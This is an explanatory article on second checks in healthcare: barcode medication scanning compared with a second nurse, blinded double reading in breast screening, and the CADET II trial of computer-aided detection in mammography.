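Wachter told AHRQ PSNet that he would not go to a hospital without barcoding. He also mentioned a study that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He thinks the true share is higher, because people may not blame technology when a doctor ignores an alert after seeing 57 others that day.

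A second nurse who independently recalculated the dose from the order would also have arrived at 38½ tablets, so hiding the first nurse's answer would have achieved little. A second nurse who knew the answer might still have prevented the overdose, because a colleague who hears "39 tablets of Septra, can you check this?" may well object to the number. The boy needed someone to question the order or look up what he took at home, and that person could have known the first nurse's answer.

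### What a scan can and cannot detect

Barcode medication administration connects a handheld scanner to the electronic record of what each patient is due to receive. A typical dose goes through these steps:

1. The doctor enters an order and a pharmacist approves it.
2. The pharmacy supplies the drug in a package whose barcode identifies the product and its strength.
3. At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband, which opens that patient's record.
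4. The nurse scans each package, and the software compares the drug, the amount and the time with the order.
5. If something does not match, a warning appears. Otherwise the nurse gives the drug and the software records the dose.

*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* says the aim of barcode scanning is to guarantee the five rights. The software can check these only against the order, and only for items that have a barcode. A syringe that a nurse has just filled from a vial usually doesn't have one.

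The table shows which errors each kind of check can detect in principle.

| Error | Barcode scan | Primed check | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Yes, if the nurse scans the band on the patient's wrist | Only if the colleague also reads the wristband | Yes, if the colleague identifies the patient separately |
| Wrong drug taken from stock | Yes, if the package has the right barcode | Perhaps, but the colleague expects the drug just named | Yes, by comparing the label with the order |
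| Wrong order | No | Only if the dose looks strange | Only if the colleague looks beyond the order |
| Wrong volume drawn up | No, because the barcode identifies only the vial | Perhaps, but the colleague expects the volume just named | Yes, by calculating the volume first |
| Wrong pump rate | No, unless the record also programs the pump | Perhaps, but the colleague expects the rate just named | Yes, by calculating the rate first |

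"Yes" here means that the check includes the right comparison. People still miss errors they could have found, and two nurses can separately make the same mistake, as the pair in Edmonton may have done.

In another case, described on AHRQ PSNet, a doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of phenytoin, a drug against seizures. The nurse misread this as 8,000 mg and gave that amount, and the patient died within minutes. The correct dose was 3.2 mL, from four vials, and the overdose would have taken 32 vials. Scanning software that counted vials would have produced a warning at the fifth, provided the nurse scanned every one. A colleague told to expect 8,000 mg might have calculated 32 mL and agreed, whereas one who read the order first would probably have calculated 3.2 mL. An independent check would have been much more useful here than in San Francisco, because the order was correct.

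### How much scanning reduces errors

The best-known evaluation is by Poon, Keohane, Yoon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*. They studied an American teaching hospital as it introduced scanning together with an electronic administration record. Observers watched more than 14,000 doses. As Digital Health reports, they found 776 errors on units without the system (11.5%) and 495 on units with it (6.8%). These figures exclude doses given at the wrong time. The error rate was 41.4% lower with the system, a difference of nearly five errors per 100 doses.

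Staff no longer had to copy orders from one record to another, which eliminated copying errors but also removed a chance to notice when an order made no sense.

The researchers estimated that the system would prevent about 145,000 potentially harmful events a year in a hospital with 1.69 million medication orders. The Hospitalist points out that they counted potential harm, not actual harm. The hospital already had electronic ordering and barcodes in its pharmacy, so other hospitals might see different results. The study also compared units that adopted the system early with units that adopted it late, and these may have differed in other ways.

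Poon and colleagues looked for errors in copying orders and in giving drugs. An order that was wrong from the start is neither kind of error, so the San Francisco dose might have passed as correct in a study of this kind. The 41% therefore provides little evidence about wrong orders.

Pharmacies have reported a similar relative reduction in errors from a much lower starting rate. In *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (2025), dispensing errors fell by 44% after barcoding was introduced, from 6.3 to 3.5 per 100,000. Wrong-drug errors fell by 57% and wrong-dose errors by 43%, as one would expect if barcoding identifies a product more reliably than an amount. But the absolute reduction was about 3 errors per 100,000, compared with nearly 5 per 100 in the bedside study, so a percentage reduction alone is a poor guide to how many errors scanning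 prevents.

### Workarounds

Scanning works only if nurses scan the actual patient and the actual drug when they give it. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) identified 15 ways staff departed from the procedure and 31 causes. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts. Others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them round together.

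Both shortcuts still produce a match on the screen. When a nurse scans a barcode on a cart, the software compares the drug with a patient's record, but the scan doesn't confirm who is in the bed. If a nurse scans several patients' drugs in advance and then mixes them up, the software gives no warning, and the record shows a completed check for a drug that went to the wrong person.

Koppel and colleagues attributed most workarounds to badly designed procedures. Some packages had no barcode, several barcodes, or a label covering the barcode. Nurses might have to wake a patient to scan a wristband before giving an intravenous drug. The researchers recommended making the official procedure easier than the shortcut. Their list shows how scanning can fail, but not how many errors the shortcuts cause.

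Many of these problems persist. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, lists unusable barcodes on drugs and wristbands, distractions, poor network connections and software that does not fit the way nurses work. In *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit*, Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau (2025) describe an American unit that wanted every nurse to scan both wristband and drug at least 95% of the time. Reported compliance in the first three months of 2024 was 58%, 33% and 50%. They also cite an intensive care unit where medication errors fell by 56% after staff adopted scanning thoroughly. A unit with compliance as low as the burn unit's would be unlikely to see the same reduction.

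### Can scanning replace the second nurse?

ISMP considers scanning more reliable than a manual double check for confirming the patient, drug and dose. A direct test of whether scanning can replace the double check would compare scanning alone with scanning plus a second nurse, preferably for one group of drugs at a time. Poon and colleagues compared units with and without scanning, so their results do not show how many of the errors that remained with scanning a second nurse would have caught.

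Recent work addresses the question only indirectly. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, a 2025 research plan, notes that most of the favourable evidence is American and that little is known about how scanning achieves its effects. The researchers will observe nurses at three English hospital trusts, interview staff and patients, and analyse whether the scanners' alerts are clinically important. The results could show which errors someone still has to catch after scanning, but the plan is not mainly about removing the second nurse.

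In *It's Not Just a System Error* (2026), nurses in Saudi hospitals said that technology should support judgement and teamwork without replacing them. One said that her system would not release a drug until a nurse had scanned it, which "really protects against accidental dosing". The scan protects only against giving something other than what the doctor ordered. The interviews record opinions, not error rates, but this nurse trusted her system much as the San Francisco nurse trusted her scanner.

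Some hospitals use both checks for dangerous drugs. Zhao and colleagues describe a 3,200-bed Chinese hospital that from January 2013 required two professionals to check independently before scanning. The rule covered narcotics and other high-alert medications, including insulin infusions, chemotherapy and intravenous heparin. Inspections and nursing records showed 100% compliance. Observers in Sydney classed only 1% of mandatory checks as independent, so the 100% figure is hard to accept as a measure of independence and probably shows only that two people signed.

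The case for replacing the second nurse with scanning is strongest for drugs that arrive ready to give, such as tablets and prefilled syringes containing one full dose. The barcode can identify the whole dose, so a colleague who only compares the label with the order repeats the software's check. The case is weaker for insulin drawn from a vial, or for heparin and chemotherapy infusions that a nurse programs by hand, because the scan does not cover the volume or the rate. Workarounds are another reason for caution with such drugs. In a study of scanning alerts for high-alert medications, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, both nurses and pharmacists used workarounds that may have made the system less effective.

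Septra tablets are among the drugs for which a second nurse's check seems easiest to drop. The San Francisco overdose is only a limited argument against dropping it, because a second nurse who checked the tablets against the order would have found that they matched. If a hospital does keep a second person for such drugs, that person would do better to compare the order with the patient's weight, diagnosis and usual dose at home.

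## Breast screening in England and the Netherlands: hiding the first reader's decision

The simulation trials with nurses did not test whether a second checker does better without knowing the first checker's answer. Breast screening suits this question better, because the software can hide one reader's decision from the next and doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. In the Netherlands, blinding the second reader led to higher sensitivity but also to more recalls of healthy women. In England, blinding was associated with fewer recalls and about the same number of cancers found. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2020) conclude in their review *Double reading in breast cancer screening* that the benefit of a second reader depends on both blinding and how a programme combines the two decisions.

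### What a second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined a year of routine data from 33 English centres, where disagreements went to arbitration. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed a series of blinded readings in the southern Netherlands, where the programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to.

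| | England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 805,206 | 99,013 |
| First reader wanted to recall | 4.76% | 3.0% |
| Either reader wanted to recall | 6.19% | 3.6% |
| Programme recalled | 4.08% | 3.6% |
| Cancers found | 7,055 | 698 |
| Cancers only the second reader found | 627 (8.9%) | 82 (11.7%) |

English second readers wanted to recall about 11,600 women whom the first readers had not recalled. Arbitration then cancelled about 17,000 recalls, so the programme recalled fewer women than the first readers had wanted to, yet it found more cancers than they would have found alone. It probably found slightly fewer than 627 extra cancers, because arbitrators may have cancelled some first readers' recalls of women who had cancer. In the Dutch series, the second readers' 612 extra recalls found 82 cancers and caused 530 false alarms. About 13% of these recalls found cancer, compared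 with 21% of the first readers' recalls.

The cancers that only the second reader found tended to be of lower grade, meaning that the cells looked less abnormal. In England, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), compared with 22.0% of the cancers that first readers found. Finding such a cancer early may save a woman's life, but some of these cancers would never have caused harm, and treating them is unnecessary.

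Neither study shows what would happen if a programme dropped the second reader. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* quotes the English researchers' warning that a single reader might perform differently from a first reader in a team. Readers who know that nobody will check their decisions may take more care, as the early-career nurses apparently did in the 2026 simulation. If so, the second reader adds less than the table suggests.

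The Dutch figures also give an idea of how much two blinded readers' misses overlap. Counting interval cancers, the first readers missed cancer in 250 of the 866 women who had it (29%), and the second readers found only a third of those 250. If the second readers had been equally good and their misses unrelated to the first readers', they would have found 71%. Most of the shortfall is probably due to cancers that weren't visible on the images. The English programme estimates that 80% of its interval cancers had left nothing to see. If the same was true of the Dutch ones, the first readers missed only about 120 visible cancers, and the second readers found about two-thirds of those.

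The Dutch radiologists were blinded to each other, but they did share one opinion. The radiographer who takes the images notes whether she would recall the woman, and both radiologists could see her note. They did not always follow it. A supervising radiologist reviewed the cases that the radiographer had marked and both readers had passed, and recalled 22 women, six of whom had cancer. (The table leaves these women out.)

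### Alternating months in the Netherlands

Blinding was awkward when mammograms were on film. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number of readers*, a Dutch study from around the end of that period, second readers tried to decide before looking at the first reader's opinion, but the researchers thought the opinion might still have influenced them. Digital images made proper blinding practical. From July 2009 to July 2011, the programme in the southern Netherlands alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded second reading, and Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared the results for 87,487 mammograms. Cooper and colleagues found no other study that directly compared the two methods within a screening programme.

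Cooper and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 83.1% in the blinded months and 75.5% in the unblinded ones. With blinding, interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women. The programme recalled 3.3% of women with blinding and 2.9% without, and most of the difference was false positives, at 2.6% and 2.2% of women. Blinding also raised the rate of benign biopsies, from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens for one biopsy method and from 4.7 to 5.9 for another.

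The higher sensitivity could simply come from recalling more women. For every 1,000 women, blinding led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found at screening, so about one in five of the extra recalls was a cancer, nearly the same proportion as among recalls in general. If readers had only become more cautious, the proportion would probably have been lower, because the extra recalls would have been less suspicious cases. The difference in cancers found at screening could have arisen by chance, but the evidence for better sensitivity, which also takes interval cancers into account, is stronger.

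Alternating between blinded and unblinded reading by month is a good design for this question. The women did not choose how their images were read, and the total rate of screen-detected and interval cancers was similar in the two groups, at 8.9 per 1,000 with blinding and 8.6 without. However, the readers knew whether reading was blinded that month, so they may have worked differently for reasons other than what they could see on the screen.

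A follow-up with 84,927 mammograms from the same programme gives the clearest sign that the first reader's decision influences the second reader. In the blinded months, 830 of 1,452 recalls (57%) came from disagreements between the readers, compared with 346 of 1,188 (29%) in the unblinded months. Recalls from disagreements fell by 484, recalls that both readers wanted rose by 220, and total recalls fell by 264. If the first readers recalled as many women in both kinds of month, the unblinded second readers agreed to about 220 recalls that they would otherwise have opposed, and did not recall about 264 women whom they would otherwise have recalled.

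Both would be signs of alliterative error, in which a radiologist repeats an earlier reader's miss or false alarm. According to Cooper and colleagues, radiologists can also repeat their own mistakes when they reread an image.

### Blinded and unblinded reading in England

Cooper and colleagues looked for this influence in the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English centres. These records came from the same trial of reading order and fatigue as those of the 805,206 women above, so the two English studies are not separate evidence. Fourteen centres blinded the second reader, 23 did not, and six used both practices. All 43 centres sent disagreements to arbitration.

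When the first reader recalled a woman, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if blinded and 74.7% if not. These are the model's estimates for a woman's first screen. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time either way. English second readers therefore seem to have copied some recalls but not decisions to pass a woman as normal. One possible reason is that a first reader passes about 95% of women, so the second reader learns very little from seeing that decision. A recall is rarer and draws attention to something on the image.

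| | Second reader blinded | Second reader unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| First reader wanted to recall | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader wanted to recall | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.57% | 3.37% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalls that were cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Blinding was associated with two fewer recalls and two more arbitration cases per 1,000 women. Sensitivity was practically the same, and the study was large enough to rule out a gain like the 7 or 8 percentage points in the Netherlands, but not a small gain or loss. Slightly more women had a cancer detected at screening when the second reader was blinded (0.88% compared with 0.86%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

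### Did blinding cause the English difference?

The first row of the table shows that first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, although first readers had no earlier decision to copy. This makes it harder to credit blinding with the lower recall rate. Cooper and colleagues offer several explanations. First readers may decide differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision, or years of independent reading may have trained them better. Centres that use blinding may also have more experienced readers or serve different populations of women.

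The overall recall rates cannot distinguish these explanations from copying, because copying alone could produce a difference of about the right size. In the unblinded group, the first readers wanted to recall 39,407 women, and the second readers disagreed about 33.0% of them. With blinding, the second readers disagreed about 38.6%. At that rate, about 2,200 more women in the unblinded group would have gone to arbitration. If centres recalled every woman whom both readers wanted to recall, arbitrators recalled only about a fifth of the women the readers disagreed about. Blinding might therefore have spared roughly 1,750 women a recall, or a little over 0.2% of the group, which is about the difference the researchers found. But the first readers' lower recall rate could also account for much of that difference.

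The evidence that second readers copied first readers' recalls is better than the evidence about how copying affected recall rates. Second readers at the blinded centres agreed with first readers' recalls less often, even though the first readers there recalled fewer women and so presumably chose more suspicious cases, which should have made agreement more common. The blinded second readers were just as likely as unblinded ones to recall a woman whom the first reader had passed, so a general reluctance to recall doesn't explain the difference.

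Among the 179,573 women at the six mixed centres, the odds of recall after arbitration were about 12% lower with blinding (odds ratio 0.883, 95% credible interval 0.834 to 0.933). Comparing results within these centres removes many of the differences between services, but not all, because readers could change the blinding setting themselves, and those who preferred to work blinded may have been better or more confident.

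In the doctoral thesis *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units* (2021), Hackney analysed recall rates for all 80 English units and found no difference in the average between types of reading or methods of arbitration. This does not necessarily contradict Cooper and colleagues, because recall rates varied between units and a difference of 0.2 percentage points would be easy to miss in a comparison of 80 averages. Hackney's surveys and interviews did suggest that seeing a colleague's decision may bias readers.

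Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding for centres that use arbitration. That seems reasonable even if blinding caused only part of the fall in recalls, because the software already offers the option and they saw no clear loss of sensitivity. The main drawback is the small increase in arbitration.

### Why the two countries got different benefits

Much of the contrast between the two programmes comes from what each does when the readers disagree. A second reader who cannot see the first reader's decision may disagree with it instead of going along with it, but what happens next depends on the programme's rule for handling disagreements.

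| Decision the unblinded second reader would copy | Effect of blinding if every disagreement means recall | Effect of blinding if disagreements go to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | None, because the programme recalls the woman anyway | The arbitrator may cancel the recall |
| No recall | The programme recalls the woman, rightly or wrongly | The arbitrator may recall the woman |

Under the Dutch rule, whether the second reader agreed with the first reader's recall did not affect what happened to the woman. Blinding could change her outcome only when the first reader had not recalled her, by leaving the second reader free to disagree. It led to more cancers found and more false alarms. Under the English rule, if the second reader copies the first reader's recall, the woman goes for tests without arbitration. When blinding prevents the copying, arbitrators cancel many of the recalls,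 and most of the women they spare from tests are healthy.

The rule does not explain everything. English second readers did not copy decisions to pass a woman, and if Dutch second readers had behaved the same way, blinding would not have raised sensitivity in the Netherlands. The Dutch readers must have been more reluctant than the English to overrule a colleague who had seen nothing wrong, or have searched less carefully after one. The rule itself may have encouraged this, because a Dutch reader who objected sent the woman to hospital on their own judgement, while an English reader only asked for another opinion. Neither study tested that explanation.

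In the follow-up with 84,927 mammograms, Klompenhouwer and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the rule. They had a third radiologist settle the disagreements afterwards and calculated what would have happened if the programme had used arbitration.

| Second reader | Disagreements | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Recalls that were cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Always recall | 3.4% | 83.2% | 22.3% |
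| Unblinded | Always recall | 2.8% | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Blinded | Third reader decides | 2.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Unblinded | Third reader decides | 2.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |

With the same women and the same first two readings, arbitration would have removed most of the sensitivity gained by blinding. Blinded reading with arbitration would have matched the sensitivity of unblinded reading without it, with about a fifth fewer recalls. When a third reader decides, blinding improves sensitivity by only 3.3 percentage points. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Cooper and colleagues point out that the Dutch researchers did not test it directly. The third reader also knew that no patient was waiting for the decision, and might have been less willing to dismiss a possible cancer in practice.

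Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues had already warned in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (2004) that a panel may miss some of the cancers on which the readers disagree. The English *Arbitration guidance*, which rests on expert opinion, calls for arbitrators with "good specificity", meaning that they are good at recognising healthy women. A service that selects arbitrators on this basis should expect blinding mainly to reduce false alarms.

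A programme could send only low-suspicion disagreements to a third reader, an option that Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues considered in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader at screening*. Dutch readers give the code BI-RADS 0 to a finding that needs more tests but has only about a 7% chance of being cancer. Limiting arbitration to these cases lowered the recall rate without lowering cancer detection or sensitivity, with or without blinding. This looks like the best way to keep what the Dutch programme gained from blinding, since a reader who strongly suspects cancer can still have the woman recalled.

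### Experience and agreement in Scotland

Who the first reader is may matter as much as whether the second reader sees that reader's decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms that 11 readers in north-east Scotland had read between 2015 and 2020. The second reader was blinded at first but could choose to see the first reader's opinion and identity. A third reader settled disagreements.

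The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when two readers always agree. Kappa averaged 0.58 but ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 across pairs. It tended to be higher when the first reader had more experience than the second (correlation −0.395 with the second reader's years of experience minus the first's).

Junior and senior readers agreed more often when the senior reader went first, which suggests that junior readers look at the earlier opinion and defer to it. If the two simply had different skills, they should agree about equally often whichever of them reads first. Four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test agreed with the same partners at significantly different rates depending on whether they read first or second.

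But nobody recorded who had looked at the first reader's opinion, so the deference is only inferred. The correlation is also modest, since the gap in experience accounts for only about 16% of the variation in how much pairs agreed. Some pairs had read little more than 100 cases together. The analysis also treated the 81 pairings as separate observations although they all came from the same 11 people, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

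de Vries and colleagues found no association between a pair's agreement and its rates of recall or cancer detection. They rightly do not take this as proof that deference is harmless. The figures for the smaller pairs were erratic, and the study had no data on interval cancers, which is where the harm from a copied miss would appear. What agreement did clearly affect was the workload. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbitrator than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. A service that is short of arbitrators might welcome that, even if some of the agreement came from a junior reader giving way.

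The researchers suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers and learn from their colleagues' decisions. This would remove independence in the pairs where deference seems strongest, based on the Scottish data. The software could instead hide the first reader's decision until the second reader has recorded one. The new reader would still learn from the comparison, and the arbitrator would still see the cases on which the two disagreed.

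## CADET II: one reader with computer-aided detection against two readers

A screening programme that is short of readers could replace the second reader with software. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and colleagues tested this in the Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II). One reader using CAD found 198 cancers, and two readers without it found 199, but the two approaches did not find all the same cancers. American studies of CAD in everyday use found little or no benefit.

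The software in CADET II predates deep learning. Screening trials now test deep-learning systems, and in one of them, MASAI, every reader saw AI output. CADET II is still useful here because readers examined most of the films with both methods, so the researchers could count the cancers that each method found and the other missed.

### How CAD marked a mammogram

The CAD programs of the 2000s generally used one kind of mark for *microcalcifications*, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, and another for masses, dense areas and distortions in the tissue. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading?*, note that suppliers kept the exact algorithms secret.

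The software marked the films but made no recall decision. Its makers intended the reader to study the films first and then accept or dismiss each mark. CAD was an unusual second checker because it analysed the image independently of the reader's opinion, but the reader saw its marks and made the final decision.

CAD was best at detecting cancers that appeared as microcalcifications. According to Azavedo and colleagues, it marked 98–99% of these, but they made up only 15–20% of the cancers found at screening. It usually marked 75–89% of cancers with other signs, and sometimes as few as 50%. Suppliers could make the software more sensitive, but only by adding false marks. There were already about two false marks per examination, or 400 for every mark on a real cancer, so a reader had to dismiss nearly all the marks.

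### The trial

In an earlier British study, eight radiologists used CAD to reread more than 10,000 old mammograms and detected 15% more cancers than the original pairs of readers, according to Health Imaging's *Study: CAD more effective than double reading images*. No patients were waiting for the results of the rereading, so the radiologists may have recalled women more freely than they would in a clinic. CADET II tested CAD during routine screening.

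Gilbert and colleagues reported the results in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They recruited 31,057 women who were having film mammograms in Manchester, Nottingham and Warwickshire between September 2006 and August 2007. The researchers allocated whole batches of films at random (Gilbert, *CADET 2 results/computer-aided detection update*, 2008).

Two readers examined the films of 1,152 women, and one reader with CAD examined those of another 1,182. The remaining 28,723 women had both kinds of reading. The two small groups had only 12 and 8 cancers, too few to compare the groups. The main results come from 28,204 of the women who had both readings, so differences between women cannot explain the results.

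The readers were 17 radiologists, two breast clinicians and eight radiographers, as Yee (2008) reports in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*. All had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 cases a year. If the two readers disagreed, a third reader or another pair settled the case, according to NEJM Clinician (2008). The reader with CAD apparently decided alone.

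| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recalls that were cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

Chance could easily explain the difference of one cancer, but it is an unlikely explanation for the difference in recalls. The percentages imply that the reader with CAD recalled about 1,100 women and the two readers about 940. Arbitration probably explains part of that gap, since it usually lowers the recall rate. Gilbert told Yee that programmes using CAD should have arbitration too. That would involve a second person again, but only for a few per cent of the women.

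The extra recalls also made CAD more expensive than double reading. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, estimated that dropping the second reader would save £1,176 in reading time per 1,000 women. In a large screening unit, equipment, maintenance and training would cost £639 and the additional recalls £764, leaving the unit £227 worse off. The estimate excludes arbitration, which would have raised the cost of double reading. The British programme had not adopted CAD with a single reader when they wrote.

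### What each method missed

The reader with CAD found 198 cancers and the two readers found 199. Together the methods found 227, so both must have found the same 170, a figure Azavedo and colleagues also give. The reader with CAD found 28 cancers that the two readers missed, and the two readers found 29 that the reader with CAD missed. Detection of a quarter of the cancers therefore depended on which method a programme used.

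This makes the two methods look more independent than they were, because the 227 leave out every cancer that both missed. If their misses had been unrelated, only about five cancers would have been missed by both. At the usual English rate of 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a group this size would have about 85. Most interval cancers leave nothing visible on the earlier image, so neither method could have found them. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged that leaving out interval cancers made their sensitivity figures too high. If the total included 85 more cancers, both figures would be about 64%.

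The software may not have caused the disagreements, because two ordinary pairs of readers would also find somewhat different cancers, and CADET II did not compare one pair with another. Only the reader with CAD found 28 of the cancers, or 12.3% of the total. In the routine English data from 33 centres, the second reader alone found 8.9% of cancers. A third reader should normally add less than a second, so the 12.3% suggests that CAD may have contributed something different. But one of the two readers may have spotted some of those 28 cancers before the arbitrator cancelled the recall.

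The type of cancer provides better evidence. For *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading* (2010), Jonathan James and colleagues had experienced radiologists review the films and record how each cancer appeared. Yee's *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* (2010) reproduces their counts.

| Main feature of the cancer | Only two readers found it | Only the reader with CAD found it | Both found it | Share that CAD marked |
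|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 13 | 16 | 116 | 87% |
| Microcalcifications | 6 | 7 | 41 | 100% |
| Parenchymal deformity | 7 | 1 | 6 | 50% |
| Asymmetric density | 1 | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| Not known | 2 | 1 | 5 | – |

The two readers did better on *parenchymal deformities* (distortions in the pattern of the breast tissue), and the reader with CAD did better on *asymmetric densities* (areas that look denser than the same part of the other breast). James and colleagues found that the differences between types of cancer were larger than chance would easily produce, but the individual numbers are small. If the two methods were equally good at finding deformities, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time.

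Cancers that only the two readers found also tended to be in denser breasts, where normal tissue can hide a tumour. In these breasts, a second reader may have helped more than the software.

James attributes the result for deformities to CAD looking for a dense centre, which they lack. That explains why CAD marked only half of them, but not why readers dismissed the marks it did make. According to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?*, the readers ignored four of the seven deformities that CAD had correctly marked. If those seven are half of the 14 in the table, the readers recalled three of the marked deformities and four of the unmarked ones, so the marks don't seem to have helped with deformities at all.

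Microcalcifications also show that a mark does not help the reader decide whether a suspicious spot is cancer. CAD marked every cancer that appeared as microcalcifications, yet the reader using it failed to recall six of the 54 women with these cancers. The two readers working without CAD failed to recall seven.

Across all types, readers recalled 160 and ignored 16 of the cancers that CAD had correctly marked. Twelve of the ignored cancers were subtle. Cancer size, breast density and the number of marks did not explain which ones readers ignored. Better software could not have prevented these misses simply by marking the right place, since CAD had already done so.

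### CAD compared with a single unaided reader

CADET II did not test one reader without CAD, so it could not show how much CAD itself added. *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled ten studies that compared a single reader with and without CAD, and seventeen that compared one reader with two. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios, where 1 means no change from a single reader.

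| Added to one reader | Cancers detected | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| A second reader, with arbitration | 1.02 to 1.15 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| CAD | 0.96 to 1.13 | 1.09 to 1.12 |

Taylor and Potts preferred double reading with arbitration. The evidence for this preference is clear for recalls, which rose with CAD and fell with a second reader, but weaker for cancers, because the two intervals mostly overlap. The midpoints of those intervals suggest that a second reader increases cancer detection by about 8% and CAD by about 4%. Taylor and Potts also warn that the effect on recalls varied considerably between studies.

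Most programmes in the United States used one reader, so the practical question there was whether to add CAD. A 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, found that CAD made reading less accurate, as Yee recounted in 2008. Seven of the 43 facilities in the study adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, and their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. Sensitivity also rose, from 80.4% to 84.0%, but radiologists used CAD to read the mammograms of only 156 women with cancer, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

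Fenton's team later examined 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres. Where centres introduced CAD, recalls rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. CADET II found the same half-point difference in recalls. The much larger rise in the first study may have come from inexperience, older software or the habits of its seven facilities.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied newer digital images in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was almost identical, and radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. They found slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD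 (1.2 compared with 0.9 per 1,000), which fits with CAD being good at detecting microcalcifications. It is uncertain whether finding these extra cases helps the women.

In the most worrying result, the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill. However, these radiologists used CAD at some sites but not others, typically for more than 90% of their readings, so the comparison rests on relatively few unaided ones. They may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, though they are confident that CAD brought no overall benefit.

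By then CAD was routine in the United States. In 2012, radiologists used it for 83% of the screening mammograms in the registries that Lehman and colleagues studied. Lehman's team estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year nationally and questioned why insurers should keep paying for it.

### Why the results differ

The order of reading matters because a reader who sees the marks first may search the rest of the image less carefully. Some early studies enforced the intended order by having radiologists record a decision before displaying the marks. In one such study in 2001, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey screened 12,860 women and found almost 20% more cancers with CAD (AuntMinnie, *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*).

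This design favours CAD because every cancer that the radiologist adds after seeing the marks counts as a gain, including any that a careful radiologist would have found alone. If radiologists take less care during the first look because they know the software will follow, the design misses the loss, as it would if the first of two nurses checked less carefully. Studies that compare readings with and without CAD do detect this loss.

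In everyday practice nobody ensures that radiologists look at the image before the CAD marks. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on visible, uncalcified abnormalities if CAD had not marked them. Reliance on the marks could therefore explain the lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists, but the study did not record whether they looked at the image or the marks first. Experiments with deliberately wrong prompts are a better test of whether radiologists rely on the marks.

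Training may have helped the British readers. Guerriero and colleagues describe a four-day course, half of it spent practising on old films. According to ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play in reading mammograms*, Marco Rosselli Del Turco, then president of the European Society of Breast Cancer Specialists, thought the results applied only to readers with more than 5,000 cases a year. He expected less experienced readers to recall more women. Familiarity with the software seems less important, since Lehman and colleagues found no benefit even after excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD. They still thought proper training might make a difference.

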